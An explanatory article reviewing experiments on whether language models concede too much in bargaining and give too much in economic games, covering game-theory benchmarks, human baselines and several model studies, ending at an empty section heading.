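# Why language models bargain softly and give generously: cooperative habits learned from human text

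## What is being claimed, and how do economic games test it?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Companies increasingly use these models as agents that negotiate, buy and share resources for a person or a firm. Researchers often test how models behave in this role using games that experimental economists run with human volunteers. These games are short, artificial situations in which every choice has a stated payoff. In many of these experiments, the models are more cooperative than would best serve their own interests, conceding early when they bargain and putting much of their money into shared pools. One explanation is that they learn this habit from the human writing they are trained on.

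That explanation has four steps. First, human writing is mostly cooperative. People explain, help, apologise and compromise in it, or describe others doing so with approval. Second, a model that learns to predict such writing becomes agreeable itself. Third, this agreeableness affects the offers and contributions the model makes in games. Fourth, those choices lose value for the model or whoever it acts for.

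Each link in this claim can fail even if the others hold. Human writing also contains feuds, frauds and plenty of advice on haggling, so the balance between cooperation and conflict needs to be measured. A model may learn to reproduce both generous and grasping characters from its training text without leaning towards either, in which case its agreeableness must come from somewhere else. A model may write warmly and still bargain hard over price. Generous play may also earn a model more if the other side reciprocates, so it may not be evidence of a cooperative habit.

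Soft bargaining and generous giving may be separate traits. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. How often a model cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, a game of mutual trust described below, did not predict how much it demanded in bargaining. Both the most and least cooperative models demanded between 32 and 51 per cent of the total. There was some overlap between the traits, since Anthropic's larger models cooperated most and, in one bargaining game, Anthropic's models asked for less than OpenAI's newest ones. Even so, findings about shared pools do not necessarily apply to price negotiations.

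### Training stages

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of mostly human-written text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. The result is the base model, which continues whatever text it receives. For example, if it receives the first half of a quarrel, it writes a plausible second half.

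Post-training covers everything developers do after that. They may train the model to imitate demonstrations of good answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). They may also train it to give answers that human or automated judges prefer, most famously with RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) and DPO (direct preference optimisation), or reward it for solving tasks. The assistants that the public uses have gone through both stages. When such an assistant gives generously in a game, its generosity could come from the human text or from the later training, and the result of the game alone cannot show which.

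### The public goods game

In the linear public goods game, each of n players starts with the same sum of money, the endowment, and decides how much of it to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor r and divides the result equally among all n players, including those who put in nothing. Each player ends with:

payoff = endowment − own contribution + (r/n) × total contributions

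The fraction r/n, called the marginal per-capita return (MPCR), is what each player gets back from one unit in the pool. The game is a dilemma when r is greater than 1 but smaller than n, because each contribution benefits the group as a whole but leaves the contributor worse off.

With four players, 20 points each and r = 1.6, the MPCR is 0.4. If all four contribute everything, the experimenter multiplies the pool of 80 points by 1.6 to get 128, and each player ends with 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three players contribute everything and one keeps everything, the pool of 60 grows to 96 and each player receives 24. The three contributors end with 24, while the free-rider ends with 44, which is the 24 from the pool plus the 20 they kept.

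A player who contributes one more point gets back 0.4, a net loss of 0.6. The loss is the same whatever the others contribute, because their contributions are a separate term in the formula. So a player who cares only about their own points does best by contributing nothing. Four such players end with 20 points each, when they could have had 32 each if they had all contributed everything. Contributing nothing is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own.

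Such players give nothing even when they play a fixed, known number of rounds. In the last round, giving can't affect any later round, so they give nothing. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change that, so they give nothing there either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Economists call this backward induction.

Experimenters often simplify the game for models. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) used groups of four, doubled the pool (an MPCR of 0.5) and made each player either give the whole endowment or keep it. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the endowment in 96 of 100 one-round trials, although the equilibrium is to give nothing.

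### Bargaining games and the prisoner's dilemma

A reservation price is the worst price a bargainer would still accept. Suppose a seller will not go below 60 and a buyer will not go above 100. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. The gap of 40 is the surplus, and the price divides it:

seller's share = (price − seller's reservation price) / surplus

At a price of 80, each side gets half. At 65, the seller gets 5 of the 40, or 12.5 per cent, and the buyer gets the rest. A researcher can score every deal this way in an experiment because the researcher sets both reservation prices. This is rarely possible in a real market, where each side hides its reservation price.

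In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, divides a sum of money, and the other must accept the split. A self-interested dictator would keep everything, but human dictators give away somewhat more than a quarter on average. The other player cannot refuse, so fear of refusal does not explain these gifts.

The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer offers part of the sum to a responder, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, so a proposer who knows this offers the smallest amount the rules allow.

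In the alternating-offers game, one player proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes the next proposal. Each refusal multiplies the sum by δ, a number below 1 that represents the value lost to delay. Suppose the players are equally patient and there is no fixed last round. Let x be the share that a proposer keeps in equilibrium. A responder who refuses becomes the next proposer and keeps x of a smaller sum, worth δx today. The proposer therefore offers exactly δx, so 1 − x = δx, and x = 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, the first proposer keeps about 53 per cent. In the price example that is 21 points against 19, so a seller who settles for 5 has given up far more than the position required.

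In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, set out the usual notation. Two cooperators earn R each, and two defectors earn P each. If only one player defects, the defector earns T and the cooperator earns S. The payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S, so each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but two defectors earn less than two cooperators. A second condition, 2R > T + S, ensures that mutual cooperation yields the largest total.

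Affonso's version of the prisoner's dilemma for models uses the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 and runs for ten rounds. The prompt explains the rules in words, lists the choices from earlier rounds and labels the two options with arbitrary letters such as J and F, so that the word "cooperate" cannot influence the model's answer.

### Over compared with what?

Over-concession and over-contribution can only be judged against a benchmark. Researchers use at least three: equilibrium play, average human play, and the best response to the actual opponent. These benchmarks often give different results.

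Anyone can derive equilibrium play from the rules of a game. In a one-round public goods game it is a very strict standard, since contributing even one point to the pool counts as too much. In some bargaining games, though, it barely limits how the surplus can be split. Suppose a buyer and a seller simultaneously name the share of the surplus they want, and each gets that share if the demands add up to no more than the whole, and nothing otherwise. Every pair of positive demands that adds up to exactly the whole is then an equilibrium, whether 50–50 or 95–5, because neither side can ask for more without losing the deal. By this standard, a seller who asks for 5 per cent from a buyer who asks for 95 has made no error.

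Average human play is the natural comparison if models learned their habits from people. A model that simply reproduced human conduct would give about as much as humans give, so inheritance is a harder explanation to support if the model gives much more. In that case, either people are more generous in writing than with their own money, or something besides the text is influencing the model.

Agreeable play loses value if it earns less than the best response, which is the strategy that earns most against a particular opponent. Exploitability is a separate measure of how much an opponent could gain by playing the best response to the model. Affonso matched models against each other and against fixed strategies. One of these was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Calculating from Affonso's payoffs gives the following totals over ten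 rounds.

| Opponent | Cooperate in every round | Cooperate, then defect in round ten | Defect in every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 32 | 50 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 32 | 14 |
| Always defects | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The right-hand column shows equilibrium play, which is to defect in every round whoever the opponent is. Against tit-for-tat, this earns less than half of what steady cooperation earns. A model that cooperates with tit-for-tat in all ten rounds is "too cooperative" by ten rounds compared with equilibrium play, but by only one round compared with the best response, and it earns 2 points less than the best response would. The same behaviour does very badly against a player who always defects.

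The ultimatum game shows the same split with human opponents. A proposer who offers 1 out of 100 is following the equilibrium, but people often reject insulting offers, which leaves the proposer with nothing. An offer that looks generous can therefore be the selfish choice. If a responder would always accept 40 but accept 10 only half the time, the proposer earns 60 by offering 40 and an average of 45 by offering 10.

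### What people do in the same games

Human averages come mostly from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier experiments. For one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, Affonso gives a mean cooperation rate of about 37 per cent and attributes it to Mengel's *Risk and Temptation* (2018), which covers 96 studies and more than 3,500 participants. That figure may not be an average of observed play, because it matches the constant term, 0.370, in Mengel's regression for one-shot games, which Gächter and colleagues reprint. The constant is the cooperation rate the equation gives when all the payoff measures equal zero. New experiments by Gächter and colleagues nevertheless support the number. Their British students played eight different one-shot dilemmas without learning the results in between, and cooperated in an average of 2.96 of them, or 37 per cent. Workers on an online platform cooperated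 in an average of 3.91, or 49 per cent.

Cooperation also depends on the payoffs. Among the students, 49 per cent cooperated when T, R, P and S were 600, 500, 200 and 90, but only 28 per cent did when they were 800, 500, 400 and 40. Mengel summarises such differences with three ratios: temptation, (T − R)/T; risk, (P − S)/P; and efficiency, (R − P)/R. In Mengel's data, risk best explained cooperation in one-shot games. Gächter and colleagues found that this result disappeared once they kept only games that meet both conditions for a prisoner's dilemma, and in their own experiments cooperation rose most reliably with efficiency. Affonso's payoffs give 0.40 for temptation, 1.00 for risk and 0.67 for efficiency. The nearest of the eight human games has 0.38, 0.90 and 0.60, and 38 per cent of the students cooperated in it. So 37 per cent is a fair estimate of human cooperation in a one-shot game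 with Affonso's payoffs.

People cooperate more when they play repeatedly with the same partner. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), they cooperated in 56.1 per cent of decisions with a fixed partner and in 28.5 per cent when partners changed. A model that cooperates half the time is therefore less cooperative than people with a fixed partner, but far more cooperative than people whose partners change. Affonso compares models' ten-round results, which range from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent depending on the model, with the human mean for one-shot games, and concludes that people fall near the middle of the range. Fewer models would count as unusually cooperative if they were compared with people who kept the same partner. The last round may be a sharper test, because human cooperation there usually settles between 10 and 20 per cent, according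 to Affonso's summary of the literature.

The standard source on ultimatum games is *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2004), a meta-analysis of 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40 per cent of the money on average, and responders rejected 16 per cent of offers. Responders rejected offers less often when the offered share or the total was larger, and proposers offered a smaller share of larger totals. An average over many countries can hide differences between populations. Henrich (2000) played the game with the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon and argued that, if the results could be replicated elsewhere, economists would have to stop assuming that all people make economic decisions in the same way. The "human average" in these comparisons is an average of the people economists happened to recruit.

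In public goods games, people contribute 37.7 per cent of their endowment on average. Affonso takes this figure from Zelmer's *Linear Public Goods Experiments* (2003), which pooled 27 studies with 711 groups. Zelmer found that people contributed more when the marginal per capita return was higher, when players could talk, when groups stayed together and when the instructions framed the game positively. They contributed less when they were experienced players and when endowments were unequal. If an experimenter changes any of these conditions when testing a model, the human average to compare it with changes too.

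Contributions also fall as the game goes on. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, assembled data from 237 public goods games with 17,940 participants. People gave 49 per cent of their endowment in the first round and 2.4 percentage points less in each later round. At that rate, contributions in a ten-round game end near 27 per cent and average about 38 per cent, very close to Zelmer's 37.7 per cent, so the two findings are compatible. A model that plays a single round and gives half its money matches what people do in their first round. A researcher who compares it with Zelmer's figure will wrongly report over-contribution.

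Researchers disagree about why people give less over time, and the answer affects what the human baseline measures. One explanation is conditional cooperation. In a survey of public goods experiments, Chaudhuri reports that many participants give more when they expect the rest of the group to give more. These players start out optimistic about what others will give, then reduce their own giving when they encounter free-riders. Burton-Chellew and West favour a different explanation, in which many people misunderstand the game at first and learn from their own results that giving costs them money.

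To tell the two apart, they worked out how much of a player's possible range of payoffs depends on that player's own choice. For a game with group size n and an MPCR below 1, the share is

influence = (1 − MPCR) / [(1 − MPCR) + MPCR × (n − 1)]

In the 20-point example, a player's influence is 0.6/(0.6 + 1.2), or one third. The higher it is, the more easily a player can notice that giving loses them points. Across the 237 games, contributions fell faster where influence was higher, as the learning account predicts.

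Burton-Chellew and West also ran an experiment in which people put virtual money into a "black box" without knowing that other players were involved, so goodwill could play no part. In groups of three with an MPCR of 0.4, inputs began at 46 per cent and fell to 15 per cent over 16 rounds, much as in an ordinary public goods game. The dispute continues, since some studies that control for what players expect of others put the share of confused participants at only 4 to 10 per cent. But confusion seems to account for part of the giving. When the MPCR is above 1, giving everything is best for both the player and the group, yet people in ten such games began by giving only about 66 per cent. The human average therefore partly reflects mistakes, and a model that states the payoffs correctly and then gives half its endowment may match that average for different reasons.

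## Do language models concede too much when they bargain?

Soft play in bargaining, like human giving in public goods games, may come from goodwill or from mistakes. In most bargaining experiments, averaging the results of all the players can't reveal soft play, because copies of one model play every side and whatever one copy gives away, another collects. Researchers have to look instead at individual offers or at how the final price divides the surplus.

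### Soft offers behind an ordinary total

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, ran the same trading game with people, language models and statistical agents built for the task. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. Green chips are worth $0.50 each to everyone. For the other colours, the computer gives each player private values drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. Players take turns proposing a swap, such as five blue chips for two green ones. The other two accept or refuse, and if both accept, the computer picks one of them at random to make the trade. Each player proposes three times, and their payoff is the increase in the value of their chips.

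The researchers recruited 216 people in the United States, who played 144 games for real money with two, three or four colours of chip. They then replayed the same starting positions with separate groups of GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent keeps track of the values the other players might have. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, then rules out any values that do not fit the others' responses.

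Qian and colleagues scored each group by dividing its total gain by the largest total that any reallocation of the chips could produce without leaving a player worse off. The Bayesian agents reached 74 to 80 per cent of this maximum, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o reached 54 to 69 per cent, and Gemini reached 42 to 45 per cent. With three colours, GPT-4o scored 62 per cent and people scored 59 per cent, so a researcher who looked only at totals would have concluded that GPT-4o bargains like a person.

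The group's total gain doesn't show how generous a bargainer was, because a concession only moves money from one member to another. Suppose a seller values blue chips at $0.20 each, a buyer values them at $0.90, and both value green chips at $0.50. If the seller trades away five blue chips, the group gains 5 × $0.70 = $3.50, whatever the buyer pays. At a price of four green chips, the seller gains $1.00 and the buyer gains $2.50. At a price of one green chip, the seller loses $0.50 and the buyer gains $4.00.

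People mostly proposed trades that would earn them something, and they usually asked for about as many chips as they offered. Both language models tended to propose trades that gained them little, and more of their proposals would have lost them money. Some of these proposals offered five chips for every one requested. Other copies of the same model readily accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered and were often refused, but they earned the most.

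Proposals that would lose the proposer money are better evidence of over-concession than lopsided chip counts. A player who values blue chips at $0.10 and green chips at $0.50 can give four blue chips for one green chip and still gain $0.10. But a losing proposal may also be a calculation error. The human players' screens showed how each trade would change the value of their chips, and a model that had to do this sum itself could get it wrong. Competence was a problem in this game, since two other models, OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, could not reliably propose valid trades. Prompting the models to draft several proposals and choose among them did not help much.

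Trading early on poor terms also made the models miss better trades later. Qian and colleagues counted cases of "forced regret", in which a player could not accept a better trade because it had already given away the chips it needed. In one example game, a player swapped nine red chips for nine blue ones and gained $1.80, then could not take the next offer of ten for ten, which was worth $2.00. This happened often to GPT-4o agents. The researchers warn that tougher opponents could exploit such agents, but this is a prediction, because they never put people and models in the same group.

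### A house sale in which the sellers gave way

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tracks how offers move during a price negotiation. A buyer who can pay up to $235,000 bargains with a seller who can't go below $225,000, and neither knows the other's limit. Four small OpenAI models each played both sides of 100 negotiations, with separate results for free conversation and for exchanges of only numbers. The human results come from an earlier dataset.

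For each side, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the offers:

offer in round x = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number d is therefore the centre of a bargainer's offers, b is half the total distance they can move, a is the speed of the move and c sets when it happens. The curve bends most sharply at two points that lie 1.32/|a| rounds apart, and more than half of the movement falls between them. The Concession-Rigidity Index (CRI) is the share of a negotiation of T rounds that lies outside this window:

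CRI = 1 − 1.32/(|a|T)

Scores range from near 0 for a bargainer that moves steadily throughout to near 1 for one that holds its offer and then moves in one short burst. In free conversation, GPT-4.1-mini's buyer scored 0.008, so the window in which it moved covered almost all of its five rounds. GPT-4o-mini's seller scored 0.74, slightly above the 0.72 of human sellers, with a window of about 1.4 rounds out of 5.3.

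The index measures when a bargainer concedes, not how much, because b does not appear in it. A buyer who raises an offer from $225,000 to $225,100 over five rounds can score near 0, while a seller who drops $10,000 in a single round scores near 1. If the offers hardly move, almost any value of a fits them and the index means very little. Shah and colleagues take the score of 0.008 as a sign of "over-compliance", but the final prices suggest the opposite. The table gives the medians for free conversation, with the seller's share of the $10,000 surplus.

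| Bargainers | Buyer's CRI | Seller's CRI | Final price | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.64 | 0.72 | $230,000 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.39 | 0.61 | $228,500 | 35% |
| o4-mini | 0.11 | 0.56 | $226,300 | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.22 | 0.74 | $225,000 | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.008 | 0.58 | $225,000 | 0% |

All four models' buyers anchored on $225,000, the lowest price the seller can accept and therefore the best price a buyer can get. Shah and colleagues nevertheless describe this as a failure to assert value. They use "anchor" for both the opening offer and the centre of the fitted curve. In either sense, GPT-4.1-mini's buyer conceded nothing in the typical deal, since it anchored on $225,000 and closed there. The same model's seller anchored on $228,000 and gave up the entire surplus, as did GPT-4o-mini's seller, the most rigid bargainer in the table. Exchanging only numbers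 made little difference, with median prices between $225,000 and $228,000.

In free conversation, three models playing the seller often weakened their position by revealing their lowest price early, against their instructions. The buyers' prompts may also have helped them. In a follow-up experiment, the buyer's prompt names $225,000 as a target price. If the main experiment's prompt did the same, a buyer could do well just by repeating that number.

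The follow-up experiment also shows that a small change to the task can turn a model from a soft seller into a soft buyer. Shah and colleagues created six scenarios in which one or both sides had a strong or weak position, and ran each with and without a description of the house and recent sales nearby. Without the description, GPT-4.1-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six. With it, the medians ranged from $230,000 to $233,800, so the buyers gave up at least half of the surplus. GPT-4.1-nano's sellers got the full $235,000 even when desperate to sell in a recession.

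In the human benchmark, people settled at $230,000, exactly halfway between two limits that they could not both see. They may have been agreeing on a market price rather than splitting the difference out of fairness, because they had recent sale prices to guide them. In the models' version of the description, nearby houses of 1,715 and 1,875 square feet sold for $213,300 and $233,600. A straight line between those two sales puts this house, at 1,846 square feet, at about $229,900.

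### Ultimatum offers can be too generous or too mean

The ultimatum game has no conversation, only a single offer. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six models how they would divide sums from $10 to $10,000, and what share they would accept from someone else. In their University of Chicago working paper, the models either play for themselves or advise a person, and the opponent is either an AI or a human. They ran each combination 50 times. In the table, a number followed by B is a model's size in billions of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts.

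| Model | Average offer | Smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Human proposers offer about 40 per cent of the sum. Three of the six models offered more than that, and three offered less. Four of the models became less generous as the sum grew, as people do. Gemma became more generous, and GPT-5 mini hardly changed.

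Llama 3.3's average of 44 per cent combines two different kinds of behaviour. It offered about 92 per cent of a $10 pot when playing for itself against another AI. Its offers fell by about 72 percentage points when it advised a person instead. One reason may be that a model has no use for ten dollars, so it loses nothing by giving the money away. The wording may also matter, because the prompts that ask for advice begin by calling the task "an economic problem", which could steer a model towards textbook answers. The advice is the more relevant result for anyone who wants a model to bargain on their behalf.

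Araujo and Uhlig conclude that all the models leave a large share of the available money on the table. To estimate this, they assume that a human responder accepts any offer of at least 25 per cent, and that an AI responder has the average threshold that the same model reported for that situation. The most a proposer can earn is then the pot minus the threshold, and:

forgone share = 1 − (proposer's payoff / highest possible payoff)

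If the pot is $100 and the responder accepts nothing below $25, a proposer who offers $50 earns $50 of a possible $75 and forgoes a third. A proposer who offers $20 is refused and forgoes the full $75. The measure therefore counts losses from stingy offers as well as generous ones.

The results show both kinds of error. Playing for itself against another AI, Llama 3.3 forwent 96 per cent because it gave nearly everything away. GPT-5 mini also forwent 96 per cent when it advised a person facing an AI, but because it offered too little. Araujo and Uhlig's regressions put its offers in that situation at about 0.7 per cent at $10 stakes and its own threshold at about 0.8 per cent, so the typical offer fell just short. A slightly larger offer would have recovered nearly all of the loss.

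The generous models often explained their offers as a way to avoid refusal. Mistral once recommended keeping $1 out of $10 and giving away $9 to make a deal more likely. This is poor advice for earning money, because an even split earns $5 when accepted and so beats a certain $1 on average if the other player accepts more than one time in five. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that RLHF has made some models too polite, although they caution that a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it arrived at an offer. Politeness does not explain why Mistral, as a responder, demanded almost half of the pot.

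### What happens when different models meet

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, matched models against each other, which can show whether a particular model loses money to its opponents. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In their price negotiation, the item cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer. Each model played 120 games as buyer and 120 as seller, split equally among the six models, including itself.

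Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents as both buyer and seller, and GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best seller but clearly weaker as a buyer. The gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini was large, although the two score similarly on general benchmarks.

In another test, Ríos and colleagues had models play against themselves and widened the surplus from 10 to 90. Sellers did better when the surplus was small, and buyers did better once it passed about 50 for Claude and 65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This may happen because sellers can't see the buyer's value, not because they become kinder. They have no reason to ask for more when that value rises, so the buyer keeps the extra money. The sellers' opening prices support this explanation, since they clustered on a few round numbers, especially 50, across 100 games with costs between 20 and 40.

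The opening price also predicted the final price closely. The researchers found rank correlations of 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini after rescaling both prices so that 0 was the seller's cost and 1 the buyer's value. They read this as anchoring, a bias in which the first number pulls later judgements towards it. But the rescaling itself can produce much of the correlation. If every seller opened at 50 and every deal closed at 48, the first offer would have no effect on differences between deals, but the rescaled prices would still rise and fall together because both depend on the same costs and values. In a convincing test, the experimenter would choose the opening price at random.

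Ríos and colleagues also ran an ultimatum game with several rounds of offers, in which the proposers were not generous and any softness came from the responders. In 24 of 25 pairings, the proposer had a win rate of at least 70 per cent. As proposer, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept an average of 83.35 units against GPT-4.1 mini, compared with 73.00 against a copy of itself.

A third game gave a different result. Two players, told to maximise their total resources, exchanged items, and the researchers counted how many items each player gained or lost, with one player's gain always equal to the other's loss. Every model other than Gemini 2.5 Pro lost items on average when it moved first, whoever it faced. These average losses were small, all below two items, and a model might reasonably give up an extra item to get a kind it lacks. They are still a sign that the player who opens the bargaining concedes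 slightly too much.

### Agreeableness or weak strategy?

An agreeable bargainer gives up money it could have got, because it values the other side's gain or wants to avoid friction. A weak bargainer tries to get the money and fails. Both can end up with the same price, but they are likely to respond differently to changes in the game. An agreeable bargainer is likely to concede in every role, and to concede more when it learns what the other side wants. A weak bargainer is likely to refuse good deals as well as accept bad ones, and to rely on whatever numbers come up in the conversation.

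*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) offers the most direct evidence on this question. Copies of Qwen3-235B, a large reasoning model from Alibaba, played a buyer and a seller negotiating ten terms of a car purchase, including the price, delivery date, warranty and interior. Each side had private weights for how much each term mattered to it. The researchers told neither side, one side or both sides what the other cared about most, and ran 100 negotiations under each condition. Each side's score ran from 0 for the worst contract it could accept to 1 for its ideal contract.

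The sellers did not use the information as a good negotiator would, by giving way on terms that matter more to the other side and demanding something valuable in return. When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer's average score rose from 0.650 to 0.719 and the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. The standard errors are about 0.015 for each buyer score and 0.018 for each seller score, so the buyer's gain is fairly clear but the seller's loss could be chance. When only the buyer had the information, both scores changed by less than 0.02.

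The models understood the information. Qwen3 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Cosentino and colleagues used another language model to extract Qwen3's beliefs about the other side from that reasoning. Halfway through a negotiation, more than 70 per cent of an informed buyer's statements about the seller's priorities were correct. The prompt listed those priorities in order, so this partly tested whether the model could read the list, but even models without the list did better than chance.

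To see where the information was lost, the researchers scored each new offer in two ways. The concession score adds up the changes that favour the other side, as the model understands its wishes:

c = Σ max(0, d × Δ)

Here Δ is the change in a term, and d is +1 if the model believes the other side wants more of it and −1 if less. The own-gain score, g, is the average change in the model's most important terms, where changes in the model's favour count as positive. If a seller cuts the price and gets nothing back, c is positive and g is negative. If the seller cuts the price but gets a better delivery date and down payment, g can be positive too.

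When the models made concessions, g was usually near zero or negative, so they got little in return. This was worst for whichever side had the extra information. Sellers tended to make offers that matched what they thought the buyer wanted, while buyers did the opposite. When the two sides wanted different options for the model of car, interior, warranty or service plan, buyers got their choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price, and average prices differed by less than $1,000.

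The overall scores somewhat exaggerate the sellers' disadvantage. A buyer can pay between $20,000 and $45,000, and a seller can accept between $25,000 and $55,000. At $35,000, the midpoint of the overlap, the buyer is 40 per cent of the way from its worst price to its best, but the seller is only 33 per cent of the way. An even split on price therefore gives the buyer a higher score. This bias in the price scores does not affect the buyers' success on the car's model, interior, warranty and service plan.

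In 123 deals for the same type of car, Cosentino and colleagues found that the final price depended much more on the first price proposed than on how much either side cared about price. This suggests that the models adjusted from the opening price instead of working out what the deal was worth to them, which is a weakness in strategy.

The researchers then tested whether a template for offers would help. Before each offer, both sides had to name something to give, something to ask for in return, and a concrete package combining the two. Individual offers became clearer, but the final deals did not become more efficient. When both sides knew each other's priorities, 20 per cent of negotiations with the template ended without a deal, compared with 13 per cent when it wasn't used. With 100 negotiations in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. Two runs of an identical condition,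 in which neither side had the template or knew the other's priorities, differed by even more, at 13 and 5 per cent. The template seems to have done little good, and there is only weak evidence that it did harm.

These results do not fit a general agreeableness well, because the same model accommodated the other side as a seller and resisted it as a buyer. The model may have been imitating roles it had learned, since sellers in human writing often try to please customers and shoppers often hold out for a better deal. That would still be a habit learned from text, but a more specific one than agreeableness. The wider evidence is also mixed. GPT-5 mini's offers were sometimes too low to succeed, and Affonso found that models which cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma do not demand less when they bargain. But sellers who volunteer their lowest price and proposers who offer 92 per cent of the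 pot are hard to explain as failed attempts to win.

### Bargainers that matched the theory

Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) reached a much more favourable verdict in an earlier study, *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*. They had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargain over a single price and compared the results with the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 solution for bargaining by alternating offers. When both sides are equally patient, the first proposer keeps 1/(1 + δ) of the surplus, where the discount factor δ is the fraction of a deal's value that remains after a round of delay. If the seller's discount factor δs differs from the buyer's δb, a seller who proposes first keeps (1 − δb)/(1 − δs × δb). The seller makes the first offer in this study, so it should get more than half, and its advantage should grow as both sides become less patient.

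When limits were hidden, the two sides reached a deal in about 92 per cent of the cases where one could benefit both. On average, the price differed from the midpoint by about 8.7 per cent of the surplus. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign of skill, but two equally soft bargainers would also meet near the middle. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and point to the transcripts, which show tough openings and gradual concessions.

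The researchers then told both sides both limits. Once the surplus was large, the seller's share stayed roughly constant as the surplus grew further, as Rubinstein's theory predicts. The share was about 63 per cent when they prompted the models to be patient and about 78 per cent when they prompted them to reach a quick deal, so impatience also shifted the price in the predicted direction. But the prompts didn't include a discount factor. The researchers calculated it from the prices. Since any steady share between 50 and 100 per cent corresponds to some discount factor, the results match the pattern of prices in the theory but don't test its prediction of their level.

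The buyers conceded more than they needed to. A seller's share of 63 per cent implies a discount factor of 0.59, which means the supposedly patient agents bargained as if one round of delay destroyed 41 per cent of a deal's value. Nothing in their instructions made delay that damaging. Patient bargainers should have ended up close to an even split.

Deng and colleagues also report that the models can exploit private information. When both sides were impatient and only the buyer knew both limits, the seller's advantage disappeared. However, the buyer also knew both limits in the comparison group. The difference was that the seller no longer knew the buyer's limit and so could not aim just below it. The experiment therefore shows that a seller benefits from information about the buyer, a benefit that Cosentino and colleagues' sellers did not get. Bargaining over a single price may be easier,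 because a seller who knows the buyer's limit can ask for a price close to it without weighing ten terms against each other.

The prompts also explain some of the difference. Deng and colleagues told their agents to be "strategic, aggressive, patient, and completely rational" and repeated that the price limit was absolute. They added the repetition because agents in earlier runs tended to compromise on their limits and sometimes treated the lowest acceptable price as a target. So the model tended to bargain softly before the researchers wrote instructions to prevent it.

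### Which roles, models and formats show over-concession?

| Format | Who conceded too much | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Chip trading (Qian and colleagues) | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, in their proposals | Bayesian agents |
| House sale (Shah and colleagues) | Sellers in the main experiment; GPT-4.1-nano's buyers in the follow-up | Buyers in the main experiment |
| One-offer ultimatum game (Araujo and Uhlig) | Llama 3.2 and Mistral; Llama 3.3 when playing for itself against an AI | GPT-5 mini |
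| Price negotiation between different models (Ríos and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 mini; Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a buyer | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Ten-term car purchase (Cosentino and colleagues) | Qwen3 as a seller | Qwen3 as a buyer |
| Single price with firm instructions (Deng and colleagues) | Buyers, when both sides knew the limits | Both sides, when limits were private |

No role leads models to bargain softly in every setting. Sellers gave up the most in the house and car sales, but they got the better deal when Gemini 1.0 Ultra's agents knew each other's limits. The model matters more than the role. Small models such as Llama 3.2 and Mistral 7B made the most extravagant offers, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was competitive in every game that Ríos and colleagues ran. None of the models in these experiments dates from 2026, so newer ones may do better still.

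Instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. A target price, a few recent sales or an order to treat the limit as absolute was often enough to change which side gave way, or whether either side did. People who use a model to bargain will usually supply such details, and these experiments suggest that their instructions will affect the price. It is still unclear how such a model would do against a human opponent, because none of the six studies had people bargain with models.

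## Do language models give too much in public goods games?

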